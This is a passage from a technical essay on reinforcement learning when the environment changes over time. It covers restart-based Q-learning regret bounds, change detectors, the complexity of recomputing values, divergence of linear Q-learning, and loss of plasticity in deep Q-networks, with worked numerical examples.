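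How often to reset depends on two costs. Learning from scratch D times costs about H√(SATD) in total, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Acting on outdated experience costs at most about HTΔ/D, because shorter epochs contain less change. (Both leave out constants and logarithms.) The costs balance at

D = (Δ²T/(SA))^(1/3)

which gives Mao and colleagues' upper bound on the dynamic regret for a version with a sharper bonus, based on the variance of what the learner observes:

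H (SAΔ)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

They also simulated the algorithm for 5,000 episodes, with both abrupt and gradual changes. It collected much more reward than an ε-greedy learner or the same algorithm without restarts. It matched an established method that also restarts, using 0.18% of that method's computing time.

### What the bound permits

For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000. Each step can lose at most 1, so even with every other factor set to 1, the bound allows 10,000 steps of total failure, all of which could come immediately after a jump. If Δ stays the same, the bound for a billion steps allows a million such failures, although their share of all steps falls from 1% to 0.1%.

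We can use the two-route world to see how much the algorithm loses. We halve all the rewards so that they fit between 0 and 1, and treat each trip as an episode. Going left gives 0.5, and the reward for going right jumps from 0.25 to 1 halfway through a million trips. With H = 1 and Δ = 0.75, the bound without its constants is about 11,400. The formula for D gives about 65 epochs of some 15,000 trips each.

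With p = 0.01, the learner takes the worse route 511 times per epoch before the jump and at most 255 times per epoch once it has adapted. In both periods it loses up to 128 per epoch, or about 8,300 over the run. The jump comes in the middle of an epoch, when the entry for right has already fallen below the entry for left. The learner therefore keeps going left until the next reset, about 7,700 trips later, and loses another 3,800, for a total loss of about 12,000.

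A plain ε-greedy learner with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 finds the better route about 80 trips after the jump, but loses about 19,000 over the run through its random picks. The algorithm with the guarantee loses less overall, even though it takes nearly 100 times as long to react.

The bound also depends heavily on how the world is described. Grouping the same trips into episodes of ten raises Δ to 7.5, because the jump then counts once for each step of the episode, and raises the bound to about 247,000. A learner that never adjusted to the jump would lose 250,000. The algorithm has to learn each step of the episode separately, even though all the steps are identical.

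If jumps recur at regular intervals, Δ grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. Suppose the reward for right switches between 0.25 and 1 every 1,000 trips, with each trip again an episode. The bound is then about 0.114 per trip, only slightly below the 0.125 that a learner loses by always going right.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Mao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H^(2/3) (SAΔ)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which differs from their upper bound only by a factor of H^(1/3). Their proof divides the run into segments, each with a different hard MDP. The transitions change abruptly between segments in a way that makes earlier learning useless.

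A simplified version with one state shows where the power 2/3 comes from. Suppose the best action is better than the others by g. With noisy rewards, the learner needs about A/g² steps to find it, so an adversary can move the advantage to another action every A/g² steps and make the learner lose about g per step. This takes about Tg²/A moves over the run, and each uses about g of the budget, so the budget lasts for the whole run if Tg³/A = Δ. This gives g = (AΔ/T)^(1/3) and a total loss of about gT = (AΔ)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

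With two actions, Δ = 0.75 and a million steps, g is about 0.011, and the best action changes about 65 times. The worst world for total regret therefore has many jumps, each almost too small to detect, rather than one large one.

### When nobody knows the budget

RestartQ-UCB's schedule depends on Δ, the amount the world will change, which is rarely known in advance. Mao and colleagues' second algorithm, Double-Restart Q-UCB, learns a suitable schedule by trial and error. It divides the run into phases of about √(HT) episodes and tries one candidate value of D in each. A separate algorithm chooses the candidates, favouring those that have earned more reward. For one-step episodes and a million steps, there are 1,000 phases and eight candidates. This search adds a term of order (HT)^(3/4) to the bound. Here that term is about 32,000, which is larger than the 10,000 from T^(2/3).

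The MASTER method in Wei and Luo's *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) avoids the extra term. It can wrap any algorithm that performs well in a nearly fixed world and meets some mild conditions. It runs copies of that algorithm over time spans of different lengths, and restarts when their results indicate a change. For episodic worlds, its bound has the optimal power of T whether or not it is given Δ. Mao and colleagues point out that the bound has a worse dependence on H, and that running and switching between many copies takes a lot of memory.

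The guarantee may also have little practical use. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, 2024) proves that MASTER's test for change never triggers in runs of practical length, so MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its regret bound is higher than the loss from failing at every step unless the run is unreasonably long. In simulations of one-state worlds with abrupt changes, methods with a dedicated change detector consistently did better than MASTER.

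A learner that doesn't know the budget can lose much more reward than one that does, even without noise. In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhang (2026) studies one-state worlds and points out that low noise reduces the number of samples needed for estimation, but the learner must still monitor actions that may improve unobserved. If rewards have no noise and never change, trying each action once is enough. If one action may improve at an unknown time, the learner has to keep checking, and the best schedule loses about √(AT). A learner that doesn't know which case it faces can't do well in both. Zhang shows that for some budget its loss must exceed a fully informed learner's by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4), which is about 27 for two actions and a million steps.

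This is consistent with Wei and Luo's result, whose optimal rate is for noisy worlds. In those worlds, a loss of order √T is unavoidable even if nothing changes, and a learner can monitor for changes without raising that order.

### Fewer and gentler restarts

Scheduled resets are wasteful when the world hasn't changed, and a full reset discards knowledge that may still be correct. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) proposes three remedies.

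A partial restart raises each entry only as far as its correct value could have moved. Q* provably moves by at most Δ_r + ½Δ_p × (the largest Q*), where Δ_r and Δ_p are the parts of the budget for changes in rewards and transitions. The factor of ½ appears because summing the absolute differences in transition probabilities counts every shift twice. If an entry is 0.3 in a five-step episode and Q* can have moved by at most 1, a partial restart sets the entry to 1.3, while a full restart sets it to 5. The advantage over a full restart is largest when rewards are rare, but the algorithm needs the budget as an input.

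An adaptive restart depends on the learner's past rewards. The algorithm sets its window to the number of episodes it needed to learn at the start. It then restarts if the estimated reward from relearning is higher than from continuing. Suppose the total reward was 40 in the first window, 100 in the best and 60 in the latest. Restarting should yield 40 in the next window and 100 in each window after that, while continuing should yield 60 per window, so restarting is better if more than 1.5 windows remain.

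A selective restart adjusts only the entries along the path to a place where something seems to have changed. The size of the adjustment comes from a rule of thumb that Nonaka and colleagues have not justified with a proof.

They tested these ideas in two artificial worlds with five actions and five-step episodes. In RandomMDP, which has five states, each action leads to a randomly chosen state, and the rewards and transitions move toward one random target after another. The other, Bidirectional Diabolical Combination Locks (BDCL), has sparse rewards and is designed to be hard to explore. In its abrupt version, the world changed every 1,001 episodes. The table shows the reduction in dynamic regret compared with RestartQ-UCB.

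| World | Type of restart | Underlying learner | Reduction in regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomMDP | adaptive and partial | RestartQ-UCB | 74% |
| BDCL, abrupt | adaptive and partial | RestartQ-UCB | 45% |
| BDCL, abrupt | selective | RandomizedQ | 91% |

RandomizedQ explores by random sampling instead of bonuses, so the 91% is not due to selective restarts alone. Its lead also shrank because it began to drift from the best policy after thousands of episodes. Each result comes from only five runs.

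Nonaka and colleagues also tuned p, which is supposed to be a probability, and found that p = 2 worked best. That value sets the bonus to zero, so Mao and colleagues' proofs no longer apply. RestartQ-UCB's large regret in these tests came mostly from restarting too often, usually when its policy was still good.

Nonaka and colleagues also acknowledge that adaptive restarts respond only to falling rewards, so they miss an improvement on a route the learner doesn't use. Scheduled resets would find it, and the researchers suggest combining adaptive restarts with widely spaced scheduled ones.

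### Detecting a change

A change detector can use more than total reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) presents Context Q-learning, which keeps a separate Q-table for each version of the world, or context. The algorithm records each state, reward and next state, and looks for a point that divides the record into two parts with different statistics. When it finds one, it switches to the table for the next context. If an earlier context returns, the algorithm resumes with that context's table, so it doesn't have to relearn everything.

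The method must be given the order of the contexts, but not their rewards or transitions, or when the changes will come. Each context must last long enough to provide sufficient data. The method also has to explore, because some changes don't affect the data collected under the old optimal policy.

In one test, a random MDP changed at step 1,000 of 2,000. With ε-greedy exploration, the detector placed the change at step 987 on average, with a standard deviation of 35. Because this average falls before the change, the figures measure how accurately the detector dated the change, not how soon it raised the alarm. In another test with five states and five actions, where the learner knew the models, the detector raised no false alarms but missed a quarter of the changes. It missed none in two larger worlds.

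Context Q-learning earned an average of 366 in a world with one change, compared with 287 for plain Q-learning. When two contexts alternated over 4,000 steps, it earned 946 compared with 867, a smaller relative gain even though the method is designed for contexts that return. Abdallah and Kaisers' remedy, which repeats updates for rarely chosen actions, did much worse than plain Q-learning in both tests, earning 103 and 253.

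A missed change could severely hurt Context Q-learning's performance because the algorithm identifies the context by counting detections. Suppose the contexts alternate between A and B, and the learner misses the first switch to B. It keeps overwriting the table for A with experience from B. When A returns and the learner detects that change, it switches to the table for B. It then keeps using the wrong table until it makes another detection error.

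Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, use a simpler detector, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) of the rewards. After the learner has settled, it measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its rewards. To detect a fall, it then updates a running score W after each reward R:

W ← min(0, W + R − μ + ησ)

The detector declares a change when W falls below a chosen threshold. With μ = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.5, W tends to rise by 0.5 per step while nothing changes, and the cap keeps it near zero. If the average reward drops to 0, W falls by about 0.5 per step and reaches a threshold of −6 in about 12 steps. If the average drops only to 0.6, W still tends to rise, so only a run of unusually low rewards will trigger an alarm. A smaller η makes the detector more sensitive but causes more false alarms.

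After an alarm, the learner resets its table, step size and exploration rate. A long history before the change therefore no longer slows relearning.

Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse with room for five items. On day 1,000, average daily demand fell from 4 items to 1.8. With the learned policy, detecting the change took 228 days on average, with false alarms in about 1% of runs. With a policy of always filling the warehouse, it took 96 days. The difference was even larger when demand rose from 2 items to 3 (344 days compared with 63), because demand that exceeds the stock isn't recorded.

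The best policy for earning reward can thus be a poor one for detecting change. Chen and colleagues' second algorithm uses two thresholds. When the score passes the first, the learner switches to the policy that detects changes fastest, and it resets only when the score passes the second. Using two thresholds earned more reward than using one, although the averages exclude runs with false alarms. The algorithm also has to be given the detection policy in advance. That policy is obvious for the warehouse, but in general one has to search for it by simulation.

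Their experiments have only one change, which comes long after the learner has settled. With several changes, missing one can make the next harder to detect. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* studies this problem for a learner that tracks a noisy average. Suppose the average is 0 for 100 observations, then 1 for 100, then 0.5. If the learner misses the first change, its baseline is the mean of all 200 observations, which is about 0.5. Comparing new observations with that baseline then won't reveal the second change.

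The paper's algorithm tries every split of the data since its last restart into an earlier and a later part. It restarts if, for any split, the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, which rises slowly as data accumulate. It misses only small or brief changes, and the paper proves that these have a limited harmful effect on later detection. The total squared error is at most of order log T per change, and no method can do much better.

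A Q-learner can't simply adopt this guarantee, because the tracking algorithm gets a new observation at every step whatever it does.

### Does regularity matter more than smoothness?

Mao and colleagues' bound allows abrupt, unpredictable changes as long as they don't add up to too much. Learning in a changing world therefore doesn't strictly require either gradual change or some structure to exploit, contrary to what Amiri and Magnússon argue. But structure can make learning possible even when the changes never stop.

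Suppose a fair coin toss before each trip in the original two-route world decides whether the right-hand reward is 0.5 or 2. The reward then changes on about half the trips. With rewards halved, Δ is about 375,000 over a million trips, and the bound for RestartQ-UCB is larger than the total reward available. But this world is also a fixed MDP with a noisy reward, so plain Q-learning converges to the averaged world's Q*. By going right, it earns an average of 1.25 per trip before halving, which is the most any learner can average without foreseeing the tosses.

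Dynamic regret is a misleading standard in this case. A policy given each toss in advance would earn an average of 1.5, so even the best possible learner has a dynamic regret of 0.25 per trip forever.

If the same two rewards instead alternate in spells of random length, averaging 1,000 trips, Q-learning with shrinking step sizes still ends up earning an average of only 1.25. A learner that occasionally checked the right-hand route, and went left during that route's bad spells, would earn nearly 1.5 if the checks lost little reward.

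Convergence depends more on the regularity of changes than on their smoothness, but converging to an average may discard most of what could be learned. The reward earned depends more on whether each version of the world lasts long enough for the agent to identify and exploit it. Context Q-learning takes advantage of this persistence and of the return of old contexts.

### How hard it is to compute the new values

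Even a learner that knew exactly what had changed would still have to work out how the change affected its values. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, ask how much computation this takes. They assume that the program knows the whole MDP and has already solved it. Each change then moves some probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state, so only two transition probabilities change. The program has to keep an approximate value for the starting state up to date through a long sequence of these changes.

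They prove that in the worst case the average work per change is almost proportional to SAH, the number of states times actions times steps, which is the size of the whole table. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is nearly a million operations for each small change. A faster program couldn't even tell reliably whether the best policy is worth at least H/4 or at most H/100.

The result assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproved conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. The general satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, and the conjecture is roughly that no algorithm solves it much faster than trying every assignment. The proof encodes the hard problem of deciding whether any set in one collection contains a set from another. Actions in the MDP represent the first collection's sets, and the changes present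 the second collection's sets one at a time. A program that updated the value quickly would solve the set problem faster than the conjecture allows.

Adding a new action is much easier. The work per addition grows only polynomially with the horizon and the required accuracy, regardless of the number of states. A new action can never lower an optimal value, which limits how often each value needs correcting. The main difficulty with a newly built road is therefore discovering it. A change to an existing road, however, can require a lot of computation even if the program knows about it at once.

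Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting, as RestartQ-UCB and MASTER do, may be preferable to updating an old solution. Their theorem supports this only in the worst case. In Csáji and Monostori's factory, where one machine in 20 broke down, keeping the old table worked much better than starting again.

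## When a neural network replaces the table

The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that a separate number is stored for every state-action pair, which is impossible in large problems. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Forager* that games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console that researchers use as a standard test, need only 128 bytes of working memory. But even 128 bytes have about 10^308 possible contents. No computer could hold a table with a row for each, and a learner would almost never return to a row to correct it.

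The usual solution is to calculate the Q-values from a much smaller set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games in the 2010s, is a neural network with about 1.7 million weights. It takes the last few screen images and produces a Q-value for each action, even if those images never appeared in training.

### One update moves many values

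The simplest version is linear Q-learning. It describes each pair (s,a) by a short list of numbers x(s,a), called features, and estimates Q(s,a) as a weighted sum of them, w·x(s,a). If an experience gives a target that differs from the old estimate by e, the update is

w ← w + α e x(s,a)

This update changes the estimate for any other pair (s′,a′) by α e x(s,a)·x(s′,a′), so the change depends on how much the two lists of features overlap. A Q-table is the special case in which every pair has its own feature, so nothing overlaps. With overlap, a delivery on one road improves the estimates for similar roads, but an update can also spoil estimates that were correct.

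Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table, and credited the finding to Watkins's 1989 thesis. The contraction argument fails in this case because it covers only part of each update. The Bellman operator still brings any two tables closer together, but the features usually cannot represent the table it produces. The learner has to use the closest fit instead, and this fitting step can enlarge errors by more than the Bellman operator shrinks them.

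### How the estimates can run away

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with a standard example from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. In one version, there are two states with one action each, and every reward is 0. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself until someone returns the learner to the first. A single weight w sets both estimates, w for the first state and 2w for the second, so w = 0 makes both estimates exactly right.

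Suppose the learner updates only the first state. The target is γ × 2w, so

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = (1 + α(2γ−1)) w

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, each update multiplies w by 1.4. If w starts at 10, the target is 18 and w rises to 14. The same update also raises the estimate for the second state from 20 to 28, which raises the next target. After 20 updates, w is above 8,000. In a table, the first entry would level off at 18 because the second entry would stay at 20.

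Each update to the second state changes w by −0.4αw, while each update to the first changes it by +0.8αw. So w shrinks only if the learner updates the second state more than twice as often as the first. A learner that updates each state on every visit easily meets this condition, because it spends most of its time in the second state. If the learner instead updates both states equally often, w diverges.

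The Bellman operator turns the estimates (w, 2w) into (1.8w, 1.8w), which reduces the largest error from 2w to 1.8w. The fitting step then raises it to 2.16w, above its starting value, because the closest fit that the single weight allows, counting both states equally, is (1.08w, 2.16w).

Sutton and Barto call the combination behind such failures the "deadly triad": shared weights, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and off-policy learning, or learning about one policy from experience that another policy produced. Rawat notes that any two of these are safe together. Q-learning always builds targets from its own estimates, and it is usually off-policy because those targets assume greedy choices whatever the learner does. Leemon Baird, who published a well-known divergence example in 1995, also proposed a method that converges, but to a different fixed point.

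### Bounded is not the same as correct

For decades, researchers widely believed that linear Q-learning could diverge in this way however the learner behaved. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) showed that a suitable way of exploring keeps the weights bounded. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, then proved how quickly the weights reach a bounded region. With a step size of α/(t+t₀), and after enough steps,

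E‖w_t‖² ≤ B₁‖w₀‖²/(t+t₀)^(B₂α) + B₃

where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of the list of weights and the Bs are constants. The learner picks at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise uses Boltzmann exploration, with probabilities proportional to exp(κQ). Once the weights are large, κ shrinks in proportion to their length, so the policy depends on the direction of w and not its size. The theorem needs ε to be small enough and κ large enough to keep the learner nearly greedy. Such a learner mostly updates the actions with the highest estimates, which are the ones its targets use, so it keeps correcting the values that might run away. In a test on Baird's example with γ = 0.99, the weights stayed bounded for all 1,500 steps.

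The first term in the bound decays whatever the starting weights were, but B₃ does not. The theorem also does not guarantee that the weights converge or that the resulting policy is good. Liu and colleagues prove a companion theorem for a Q-table, in which the squared distance to Q* goes to zero. They also cite a proof that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard, and so probably intractable in general, even if Q* is an exact weighted sum of the features.

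Other recent theorems prove convergence to a definite limit, though usually not to Q*. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives finite-time bounds on convergence to the table that the Bellman operator and the fitting step, combined, leave unchanged. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a modified algorithm that caps its estimates and computes its targets from an older copy of the weights. This algorithm is provably stable, up to an error that depends on how well the features can represent the values.

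### Stuck at the old optimum

Even ideal features do not guarantee the right limit. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) construct a world with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. They use costs instead of rewards, so lower values are better. The first of the two features is Q* itself, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right. The second is the correct Q-table for different costs in the same world. With nearly greedy exploration and ε = 0.001, the learner has a second stable limit close to (0, 1). Mehta and Meyn ran it 500 times from one starting point between the two limits, and about half the runs reached each limit.

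Under the published costs and transition probabilities, the policy from the wrong limit has an expected discounted cost of 6.56 from the first state, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy.

The example also describes a sudden change. Suppose the second set of costs applied until yesterday and the learner had learned it perfectly, so its weights are (0, 1). Overnight the costs change to the first set. The main difference is that one action in the first state now costs 1.03 instead of 4.49, which makes it the best choice. The old weights are almost exactly at the wrong limit, and with small step sizes they will probably stay there, even though the learner never stops exploring.

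A table would recover, because each rare try of the improved action would lower its entry and nothing would raise it again. Here, the old policy visits the same two state-action pairs on nearly every step, and their costs haven't changed. The old weights fit both pairs perfectly, and two pairs are enough to determine two weights. If the learner tried the improved action once and then returned to its old policy, the cost would be about 5.10, but the weights give an estimate of 8.57. Each try moves this estimate closer to the true cost, but the thousands of ordinary steps that follow move it back.

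If the learner instead acts completely at random, Q* is the only limit in this world and the learner reaches it from any start. Acting at random does not always work, though. In another of Mehta and Meyn's examples, with a single weight, a fixed random policy can leave the algorithm with no limit or make it diverge from some starting weights. They suggest running the algorithm many times and keeping the best result, which is sensible with a simulator but impossible for a learner that cannot start over.

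### What happens in deep Q-networks

The linear theorems don't cover neural networks, because a network's estimates are not simple weighted sums. To make learning more stable, DQN stores recent experiences in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. It also computes its targets from a copy of the network that it refreshes only occasionally. In the two-state example, such a copy slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

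Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with three runs of each. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 100 in size. With plain Q-learning targets, 61% of runs produced estimates beyond that limit. The estimates often rose above a million, but then usually fell back below 100, and none grew without bound. With a second adjustable number, the values in the two-state example also rise sharply and then return to zero. But more flexibility was not reliably safer, since larger networks exceeded the limit more often than small ones.

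So outright divergence is rare in practice. After a sudden change, networks have a different weakness.

### Networks that stop learning

A Q-table with a constant step size recovers from a change equally quickly no matter how long it has trained, but a neural network may not. A network trained on the old world can learn the new one more slowly than a network with fresh random weights would, a problem known as loss of plasticity.

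This could happen in principle because many networks are built from ReLUs, units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. When the total is negative, a small change to the unit's weights has no effect on the network's estimates, so training doesn't change those weights. A unit whose total is negative for every input in the new world is dead. If a whole layer is dead, the network gives the same Q-values in every state, and ordinary training cannot revive it. The guarantee that Q-learning converges from any starting point therefore does not hold for networks, however long they train.

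Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed something close to this in Rainbow, a highly tuned descendant of DQN. Their agent played five Atari games in a fixed cycle, with 20 million frames per visit, and kept its weights and replay buffer throughout. They compared it with an idealised agent that resets completely at every switch. Instead of running that agent, they repeated the learning curve from Rainbow's first visit to each game.

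Rainbow did well on the first visits. On later visits it learned more slowly and usually ended with a worse policy, until in some games it did not improve. Forgetting alone cannot explain this, since the reset agent also forgets everything. Tests with ten games, other visit lengths and ordinary DQN gave similar results.

Measurements of a network trained on a repeating cycle of ten games suggest that its units were dying. By the tenth visit to the game Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first visit, although its errors had grown. The figure was 75% for an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames. In the layers of the ten-game network that turn image features into values, fewer than 1% of the units were still active.

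To keep units active, Abbas and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a pair, one receiving the total and the other its negative, so that one of the two is almost always active. About half the units then stayed active, and the agent matched or beat the reset agent in all five games, but it still had to relearn each game on every visit. Because the experiments took weeks and each curve averages only five runs, the researchers say they show that such failures can occur, not that they always will.

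### Suggested causes and current remedies

Dead units are probably only part of the explanation. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause is unknown, and Tang and colleagues still call it "elusive" in 2026. They list several other possible causes. Training may erode the properties of fresh random weights that make learning easy. The size of the targets may change too much between tasks. Some apparent losses may come from badly chosen settings, such as the learning rate.

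*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory that applies even in a fixed world. A learner that builds targets from its own estimates changes those targets as it improves, so each round of training is in effect a new task. On this view, a sudden change in the world adds to a difficulty the learner already faces.

Most remedies either constrain the weights during training or reset some of them. Unlike resetting a Q-table, which only discards old estimates, resetting a network also restores its ability to learn. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) limits the loss of useful knowledge with soft resets, which periodically move the weights partway toward new random values. It applies them only to the parts of the agent that guide exploration, not to the main value network. Without resets, the share of nearly inactive units grew and exploration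 eventually stalled. Stronger soft resets let the agent reach substantially more states.

Combining remedies for plasticity loss does not always help. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that learn Q-values alongside a separate policy on three simulated control tasks, with varying amounts of noise. Methods for preserving plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observations became noisier. But resets alone worked better than resets combined with layer normalisation, another popular remedy, at every level of observation noise. In the hardest settings the main problem was unstable value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity, and keeping the network plastic does not remove the deadly triad.

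Tang and colleagues question whether plasticity is the right thing to fix. Their agents gather mushrooms in a grid world where they see only a small area and the rewards can change over time. DQN and PPO, a method that adjusts its policy directly, both lost plasticity. The remedies proposed for this loss helped somewhat, but giving the agents a memory of earlier observations helped more. Memory would also help a delivery driver who can't tell what season it is.

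### When earlier training helps

Old weights can also help. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained DQN on one Atari game for 10 million steps and then moved it to another. They replaced the final layer, because the games have different actions, and kept the rest. The table compares the transferred network's average scores with those of one trained from scratch on the new game, over three runs each.

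| Earlier game | New game | Fresh network | With earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 |

Most of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The clear results are that training on Space Invaders first improved performance on Breakout and halved the score on Pong. Halvagal and colleagues point out that Space Invaders and Breakout share a direction of mirror symmetry and that Pong's is different. That can't be the whole explanation, because Breakout has the same symmetry as Space Invaders, yet training on it first did not harm learning on Pong.

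The length of the earlier training seems to matter too. When the researchers trained on the first game for 200 million steps instead of 10 million, the effect on the second game was neutral or negative, and they suspect loss of plasticity. However, Bordne and Biedenkapp found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, so short training is not necessarily safe.

The other likely factor is how similar the new world is to the old one. Abbas and colleagues also cycled Rainbow through different modes of a single game, a milder change than switching games. In Freeway, Rainbow recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and exceeded its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it held steady in all modes but one. But in Breakout it lost plasticity, most severely in modes that gave the player new ways to control the ball. The researchers concede that it is hard to predict which changes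 will count as similar.

A learner could instead decide case by case how much of its past to use. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a fast learner an adaptive warm start in each new game, based on knowledge from earlier games. The learner adapted well across ten sequences of miniature Atari games and on two full-size ones.
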